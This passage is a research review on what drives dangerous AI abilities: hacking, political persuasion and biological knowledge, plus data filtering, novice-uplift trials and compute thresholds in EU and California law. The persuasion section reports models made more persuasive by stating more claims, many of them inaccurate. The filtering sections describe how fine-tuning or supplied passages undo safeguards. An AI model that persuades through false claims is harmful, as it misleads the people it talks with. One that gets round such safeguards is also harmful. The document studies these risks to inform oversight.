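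Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in a small test of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money. They used 12 flaws reported after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 in simulation, and the total value at stake in its exploits was about 75% higher than for the next-best model. Memorised descriptions of the flaws cannot explain that lead. However, Anthropic could have trained Mythos Preview on more code or more programming tasks than it used for earlier models, which this kind of test would not reveal.

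## What do experiments on persuasion and biological knowledge show?

Outsiders cannot separate the causes of the gains in hacking, but researchers have deliberately varied the causes of two other risky abilities: persuading people and answering questions about dangerous biology.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that was told to argue for it, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

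The researchers varied four things:

- Scale: the models ranged from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Grok 3, which used roughly 64,000 times as much training compute.
- Post-training: some models got extra training or selection aimed at persuasion.
- Prompting: each model received one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts and evidence.
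- Personalisation: some models had information about the participant, such as age, party and reasons for the first rating.

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, open models with identical post-training | +1.83 |
| Ten times the training compute, models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 (could be zero) |
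| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be zero) |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open models | +2.32 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, commercial models | +0.63 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |

The second row is the cleanest test of scale, because the researchers gave all the open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. But the two models with the most compute were Llama models trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the Qwen models were trained on 2.4 to 4 trillion. Some of the apparent effect of scale may come from Meta's choice of training text.

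The strongest method on open models used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues count this as post-training, but it leaves the Llama model's parameters unchanged and works more like a scaffold. It also relies on a much larger model to judge the replies, so it does not show that a small model can become this persuasive by itself.

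Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-future gains in persuasion will come more from post-training and prompting than from scale. Their main evidence is the 3.50-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size. According to their fitted line, a model would need more than 100 times the compute to gain as much. But this is a single comparison, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed. The researchers' own method added only 0.63 points to commercial models, less than the estimated gain from ten times the compute. They suggest the gain was small because commercial models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

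### The cost in accuracy

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to state more facts. The researchers counted 466,769 checkable claims and found that each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted to use evidence and fewer than 10 under other prompts.

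Many of the extra claims were wrong. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% under another prompt to 62% under the evidence prompt. The newer version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Among the open models with identical post-training, however, larger ones were more accurate and more persuasive.

False claims seem to be a by-product of saying more rather than what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. They estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, post-training and personalisation at 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Almost 30% of the claims in conversations with this combination were inaccurate.

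### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 experiments compared models with one another, not with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from four companies against several groups of people. The models used the evidence prompt that had worked best before. They moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

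One experiment limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI without limits wrote 294 words in under a second. When the AI was held to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds, its lead over the debaters, who had since had eight hours of coaching, fell from 4.1 points to zero. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

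Writing speed explains why models persuade better than people more than it explains the differences between models. Even a very small model writes faster than a human debater, yet the small models in the 2025 experiments were the least persuasive. Speed helps only if the model can produce relevant material, which depends on its training.

The AI's advantage extended to behaviour in a separate study, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

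### Training a model without dangerous biology

For biology, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) held scale fixed and changed the training text. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. One model trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder filter used a trained classifier in the last stage of pre-training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. To keep the token count equal across all models, the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once.

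The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological threats but not hazardous in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a cloze version, which lists no options.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze version. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but kept some knowledge or some skill at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology. Because the models had the same design and the same number of parameters and training tokens, the difference in dangerous knowledge must come from the training text.

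The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the removed topics, and the models still resisted learning the material better than models with other safeguards in nearly every test. Earlier safeguards, which developers apply after pre-training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same text taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. This suggests that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the model, while filtering keeps the model from learning it.

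### Supplying the knowledge in context

A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question, while in the open-book version it also saw a passage that contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book version.

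Filtering therefore removed the model's knowledge of the facts but not its ability to read and apply them. A search tool supplies information the model never learned, so it could undo much of the filter's effect without changing the model's parameters. Whether training data explain a missing ability therefore depends on which tools the model has.

The open-book test is easy, though. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract, and they gave the model the right passage. The experiment did not test finding the right documents, combining several of them or noticing errors, all of which a real user would have to do. The researchers also point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can search for the information themselves, so the model may add little.

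Circuit breaking complemented the filter, because models with circuit breaking failed many questions even when given the passage. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could apply the open-book result by training one model without the dangerous material and connecting it to a restricted database only for trusted users.

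### Filtering in other models

Two studies that filtered training data for models of several sizes found that filtering had more effect on the larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small don't have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within them.

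They expressed the damage in compute, much like a compute-equivalent gain in reverse. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size. The figure of 7,000 is less certain than this trend. If compute rises with the square of model size, the largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so the 7,000 estimate seems to rely on extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model.

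Although the factor grows, larger filtered models are still better at medical text than smaller ones. They improve more slowly than unfiltered models do, so the gap between the two widens. Testing filtering only on small models would therefore underestimate its effect on larger ones.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same interaction between data and size in models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed one category of proteins from the training data and trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced ability on that category more in larger models. But fine-tuning on data from that category restored the ability, and this cost about $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

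That conflicts with the durability that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The models differ in both type and size, so nobody yet knows which difference is responsible. In both cases, whoever retrains the model needs the removed data, and a filter protects less if those data are easy to get. The question matters in practice because some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing a model openly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

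It may be possible to make the knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model at intervals to predict such text badly. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone.

AI companies use filtering too, but they publish little about it. In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch. The models' accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to chance, with no loss of useful abilities. Most of the measured knowledge remained. For example, if chance is 25% and an unfiltered model scores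 55%, the filtered model would score 45%.

OpenAI has said it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of its open-weight model's pre-training data (Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues note that none of the developers who mention such filtering say precisely what they removed or how they measured the result.

### Does AI help novices?

All these tests measure a model's knowledge, but the danger depends more on what a person can do with the model's help. Trials with novices have produced very different results for computer work and laboratory work.

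*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with AI outscored the experts, who had the internet but no AI. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

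In the laboratory, access to AI models made little difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. They had eight weeks to complete a series of hands-on tasks, a harmless substitute for work that someone could misuse. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

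So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a combined analysis estimated its success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times the internet group's (range 0.74 to 2.62).

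One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

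If all 60 had worked from a sound plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished that task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who recognised good advice may also have been better at practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could show a larger benefit. A repeat would still not show whether scale, data or post-training corrected the advice, because the newer models differ in all three.

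The two trials are compatible because model advice can directly raise a person's score on a computer-based problem, while in a laboratory the person must also carry out the advice. Laboratory work requires both a correct plan and practical skill, so improving one helps little when the other is lacking. The benefit may also differ for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in adjacent fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, but neither trial tested such people.

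### How the range tested changes the answer

Which factor has the largest effect depends partly on how much the researchers varied each one. The persuasion results make post-training look stronger than scale because they compare it with a single tenfold increase in compute. Among the open models with identical post-training, compute rose about 5,000-fold from the smallest to the largest, or 3.7 tenfold increases. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, the total effect is 6.8 points, nearly three times that of the reward model and more than that of any other change in the experiments. Scale therefore mattered most across the models tested. Post-training may still matter more for the next improvement to a leading model, because another tenfold increase in compute would be very expensive.

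*Deep Ignorance* has the opposite limitation. O'Brien and colleagues varied the training data but not scale, so data explain the whole difference in knowledge between their models. Those models were trained with roughly a thousandth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. A much larger model might work out some of the facts filtered out of its training data from the ordinary biology that remained, or make better use of documents it found. Rathi and Radford's results suggest instead that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but they measured how well models predict text, and their largest model was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

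A weak effect of scale within a study may also not hold for larger models. The persuasion estimate assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. At the top of the compute range, the evidence comes from a few commercial models with different and undisclosed post-training, and their results are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.2 points per tenfold increase to a gain of 1.9. The gains could shrink with scale, because people who already agree can't be persuaded much further and others may be hard to persuade with any argument. They could also grow if larger models become able to do something that none of the tested models could, such as checking their claims without making fewer of them.

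## When does a one-cause explanation of a dangerous ability fail?

People usually look for the cause of a dangerous ability because they want to control it. A one-cause explanation therefore has to predict what happens when someone changes only that factor. The prediction can fail because the factors interact, because one can substitute for another, or because the evidence is incomplete.

### All needed, or any one enough

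Suppose three factors could help a model carry out an attack: large scale, training data about hacking, and a tool for running commands. The table shows two extreme possibilities:

| Factors present | Success rate if all three are needed | Success rate if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One | 0% | 100% |
| Two | 0% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

If an attack needs scale, training data and tool access, removing any one of them lowers its success rate from 100% to zero. A researcher who credits each factor with the loss from its removal will therefore assign 300 percentage points of credit for a 100% success rate. Each factor is necessary, but none is enough alone. PaLM's answers to questions in Persian similarly required both its training text and 62 billion parameters.

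If scale, training data and tool access are each enough to make an attack possible, removing only one of them won't stop it. Testing them one at a time therefore gives each factor zero credit, although removing all three would stop the attack. O'Brien and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern in their experiments on biology knowledge, where filtering the training text lowered a model's performance only slightly when the question came with a passage containing the answer.

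When an attack needs all three factors, adding one to a system that has none gains nothing, and blocking one stops the attack completely. When any one factor is enough, adding one gains 100 points and blocking one does nothing. Researchers therefore learn more from running both tests than from running either alone. The Shapley value can't distinguish the two situations because it gives each factor 33.3 points in both.

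### Gaps in the evidence

When developers change several factors at once, more test runs measure the total gain more precisely but do not show how much each factor contributed. To find that out, researchers need to test a model with only one of the changes. Outsiders have no such model for the jump in hacking ability between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

A test can also leave out tools, money or skilled prompting that real users will have. If the model then fails, the evaluator may conclude that the model is too small or lacks the knowledge, when better software would have been enough. For example, Booz Allen reported that a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Mythos once it had an attack harness.

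An effect measured over a narrow range may not hold outside it. If performance on a task stays at chance up to 10²² training operations and rises after that, a study that stops at 10²² will find no effect of compute. The range tested can also change the ranking of causes, as it did for scale and post-training in the persuasion experiments.

### When one cause is enough

A one-cause explanation is adequate if changing that factor alone has about the same effect in every realistic combination of the other factors. It can also be adequate for a limited question. For example, the training text explains why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* knew less about biological threats than the unfiltered one, but not how useful the filtered models would be with a search engine.

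A rule that limits one factor can work even when a dangerous ability has several causes, provided that the ability needs that factor. If an attack needs both a large model and a terminal, keeping large models away from attackers will prevent it, although size alone does not explain it. The rule fails if attackers can make up for the missing size in some other way. The success of any one-factor rule therefore depends on whether something else can replace that factor, and how easily.

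### Compute thresholds in the EU and California

The best-known rules of this kind use training compute. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes the developer's duties and the Commission's powers under this rule. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. It also has to test the model, assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can put a model that falls below the threshold in the same class, based on its own assessment.

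These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

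The threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission can change it without a new law. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to cross it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

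California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company with less revenue could therefore train a model above the threshold and still avoid most of the duties. The law's future is uncertain because the US government wants a federal framework that would override state laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026.

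Anthropic's chief architect put most Claude models of 2026 at under 10²⁶ operations each. If that figure includes post-training, California's definition of a frontier model does not cover those models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a related worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the threshold.

### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. None of the policies Hooker reviewed justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as the threshold. Justifying either number would require predicting which dangerous abilities appear at that level, and researchers have a poor record of doing so. Forecasts have improved since 2024, but the successful ones hold the training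 data and methods fixed, while a law has to cover developers whose data and methods differ.

Small models have also improved quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon with 180 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they measure models by parameter count rather than training compute. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations, a lot for a model of its size. Newer models were probably also trained on more questions like those in the tests.

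Hooker's objection about systems is harder to answer. A compute threshold applies to one model, but the danger often depends on the system that model is part of. The 2024 policies did not specify how to count compute when several models work in sequence, or how to treat an agent with tools. They also treated two models with equal compute as equally risky, even if only one had received safety training. Hooker recommends adjusting the threshold each year to reflect the models released, and combining it with an index of several risk measures.

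### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) agree in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is a crude guide to risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 in a simple chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8³, or about 0.5.

They still defend compute thresholds as a first filter. In their scheme, a company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the government and test the model. The safeguards the model needs then depend on the test results rather than the compute. The filter can be crude because it only has to pick out the few models that need a close look.

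Heim and Koessler prefer compute to better measures of risk mainly for practical reasons:

- A developer can estimate compute before training begins, while nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.
- Cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data.
- A developer who cuts compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer who lowers a test score may keep a strong one.
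- Compute tracks cost, so the rules fall on rich companies. In 2024, renting the chips for a final training run cost roughly $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the only harm is an unnecessary test. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which may not be tested at all. Heim and Koessler leave some of those models to other regulation, and the EU can classify them individually, but only if the Commission notices them first.

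The filter works only if the dangerous ability requires large-scale training, and the evidence for this is now weaker. Erben, Heim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the link between pre-training compute and ability had weakened as developers turned to synthetic data and longer reasoning. They still recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Based on the chief architect's statement, that change would have removed most 2026 Claude models from automatic coverage.

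Their recommendation makes sense if regulators have few staff. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given ability takes less compute every year, while limited capacity to test models is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. A relative threshold would keep the list of covered models short, but it would drop older models as training runs grow, even if their abilities are still dangerous.

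### Cheap improvements and run-time compute

Developers can improve a model after pre-training with very little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates, by Davidson and colleagues among others, that such improvements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold, and another fine-tunes it to use tools with 1% as much compute. The total becomes 5.05 × 10²⁴ operations, still about half the threshold. On the tasks where the improvement helps, the model may now perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations.

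Counting post-training compute therefore does little to close this gap, although the EU and California both count it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised against counting it, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Erben and colleagues advise counting all compute that directly changes the released model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. Counting post-training compute matters more for developers who use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. Distillation can also keep a capable model below the threshold (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

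Compute used at run time raises a different problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to run-time compute. It suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ with repeated sampling and longer reasoning, though this hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured.

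Run-time compute can replace training only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra run-time compute could make models below a threshold as powerful as those above it, but notes that the gains level off. A GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal run-time compute unless researchers first found better ways to use it.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes to combine the two kinds of compute in one measure:

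combined measure = a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute)

The weights are a and b. If b is half of a, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 100 times the run-time compute to reach the same value. The formula assumes this trade-off continues indefinitely, which conflicts with the levelling off. The formula is also awkward as a legal test because run-time compute depends on the user. Using the same model, one person may spend a cent on a question and another $10,000.

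The cost of run-time compute gives some protection against mass misuse, because every use has to be paid for. It protects much less against a single attack, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network cost only $168.

### Filtering data and restricting tools

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data does not stop users from supplying it later. Hooker notes that some models accept whole books in a prompt, so a user can include sensitive biological material with the question. Users can also fine-tune a model on the removed text, so filtering is most useful when that text is hard to get or when the developer keeps the model's parameters private.

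Developers can also evade rules based on the content of training data by diluting that data. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. For a model trained only on 1 trillion tokens of biological data, adding slightly more than 1 trillion tokens of other text would roughly double the compute but raise the threshold a thousandfold, and the model would still be trained on all the biological data. The lower threshold also covered models of no obvious danger, such as xTrimoPGLM, which exceeded it about sixfold without presenting a clearly different risk from earlier models.

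Restricting tools works only if the model cannot get the same help elsewhere. A developer can remove the terminal from its own chat product, but a customer using the model through a programming interface can write a short program that runs the model's commands. The developer of an open-weight model has no control over its tools at all. Strong models can also write some of the tools they lack, as both GPT-6 Astra models did during the institute's test. Restrictions are more likely to hold for what software can't reproduce, such as laboratory equipment or a login to a particular company's network.

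### What safety tests have to include

All these rules depend at some point on tests of what a model can do, and a test without the right tools also leaves out a factor. The EU's most detailed requirements are in a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of this code covers only the most advanced models, but under its principles, risk assessments should include other software that a company can foresee the model being built into, as well as the computing resources available at run time.

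Companies that sign the code must write a safety framework and carry out a full risk assessment before release. In the framework, they must also name points at which they will run lighter tests. Those points can depend on training compute, run-time compute, who has access to the model, or its "affordances", meaning what it can do in its surroundings. A company could therefore schedule a new test for the day it gives an old model a web browser, even though the model's training compute is unchanged.

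The code also requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Elicitation must match the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. Methods include adjusting run-time compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. The institute compared eight developers and found practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts per task in some tests on weapons of mass destruction.

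Whether five attempts are enough depends on the attacker. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, five attempts will produce at least one success about 5% of the time, and 300 attempts will about 95% of the time. An attacker who can easily recognise a success, such as a working exploit, may well make 300 attempts. Five may be more realistic for someone who has to test each answer in a laboratory.

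Heim and Koessler likewise argue that evaluators should fine-tune and otherwise enhance a model before judging what it can do. They would repeat the tests periodically and for new model families, because testing every small modification would be impractical. Improvements that outsiders make between tests could therefore go undetected.

The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, so its tests show good practice rather than a legal requirement. In 2026 it tested models with their safeguards off on one simulated network and with up to 100 million tokens per attempt on another. A model's failure under such conditions is better evidence of safety than failure in a short test, but the model could still succeed with a bigger budget.

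Under the EU's AI Act, a model below 10²⁵ operations gets no thorough elicitation unless the Commission classifies it individually, however good the software that users build around it. The code also lacks the legal force of a technical standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only a company that follows such standards is legally presumed to comply, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.
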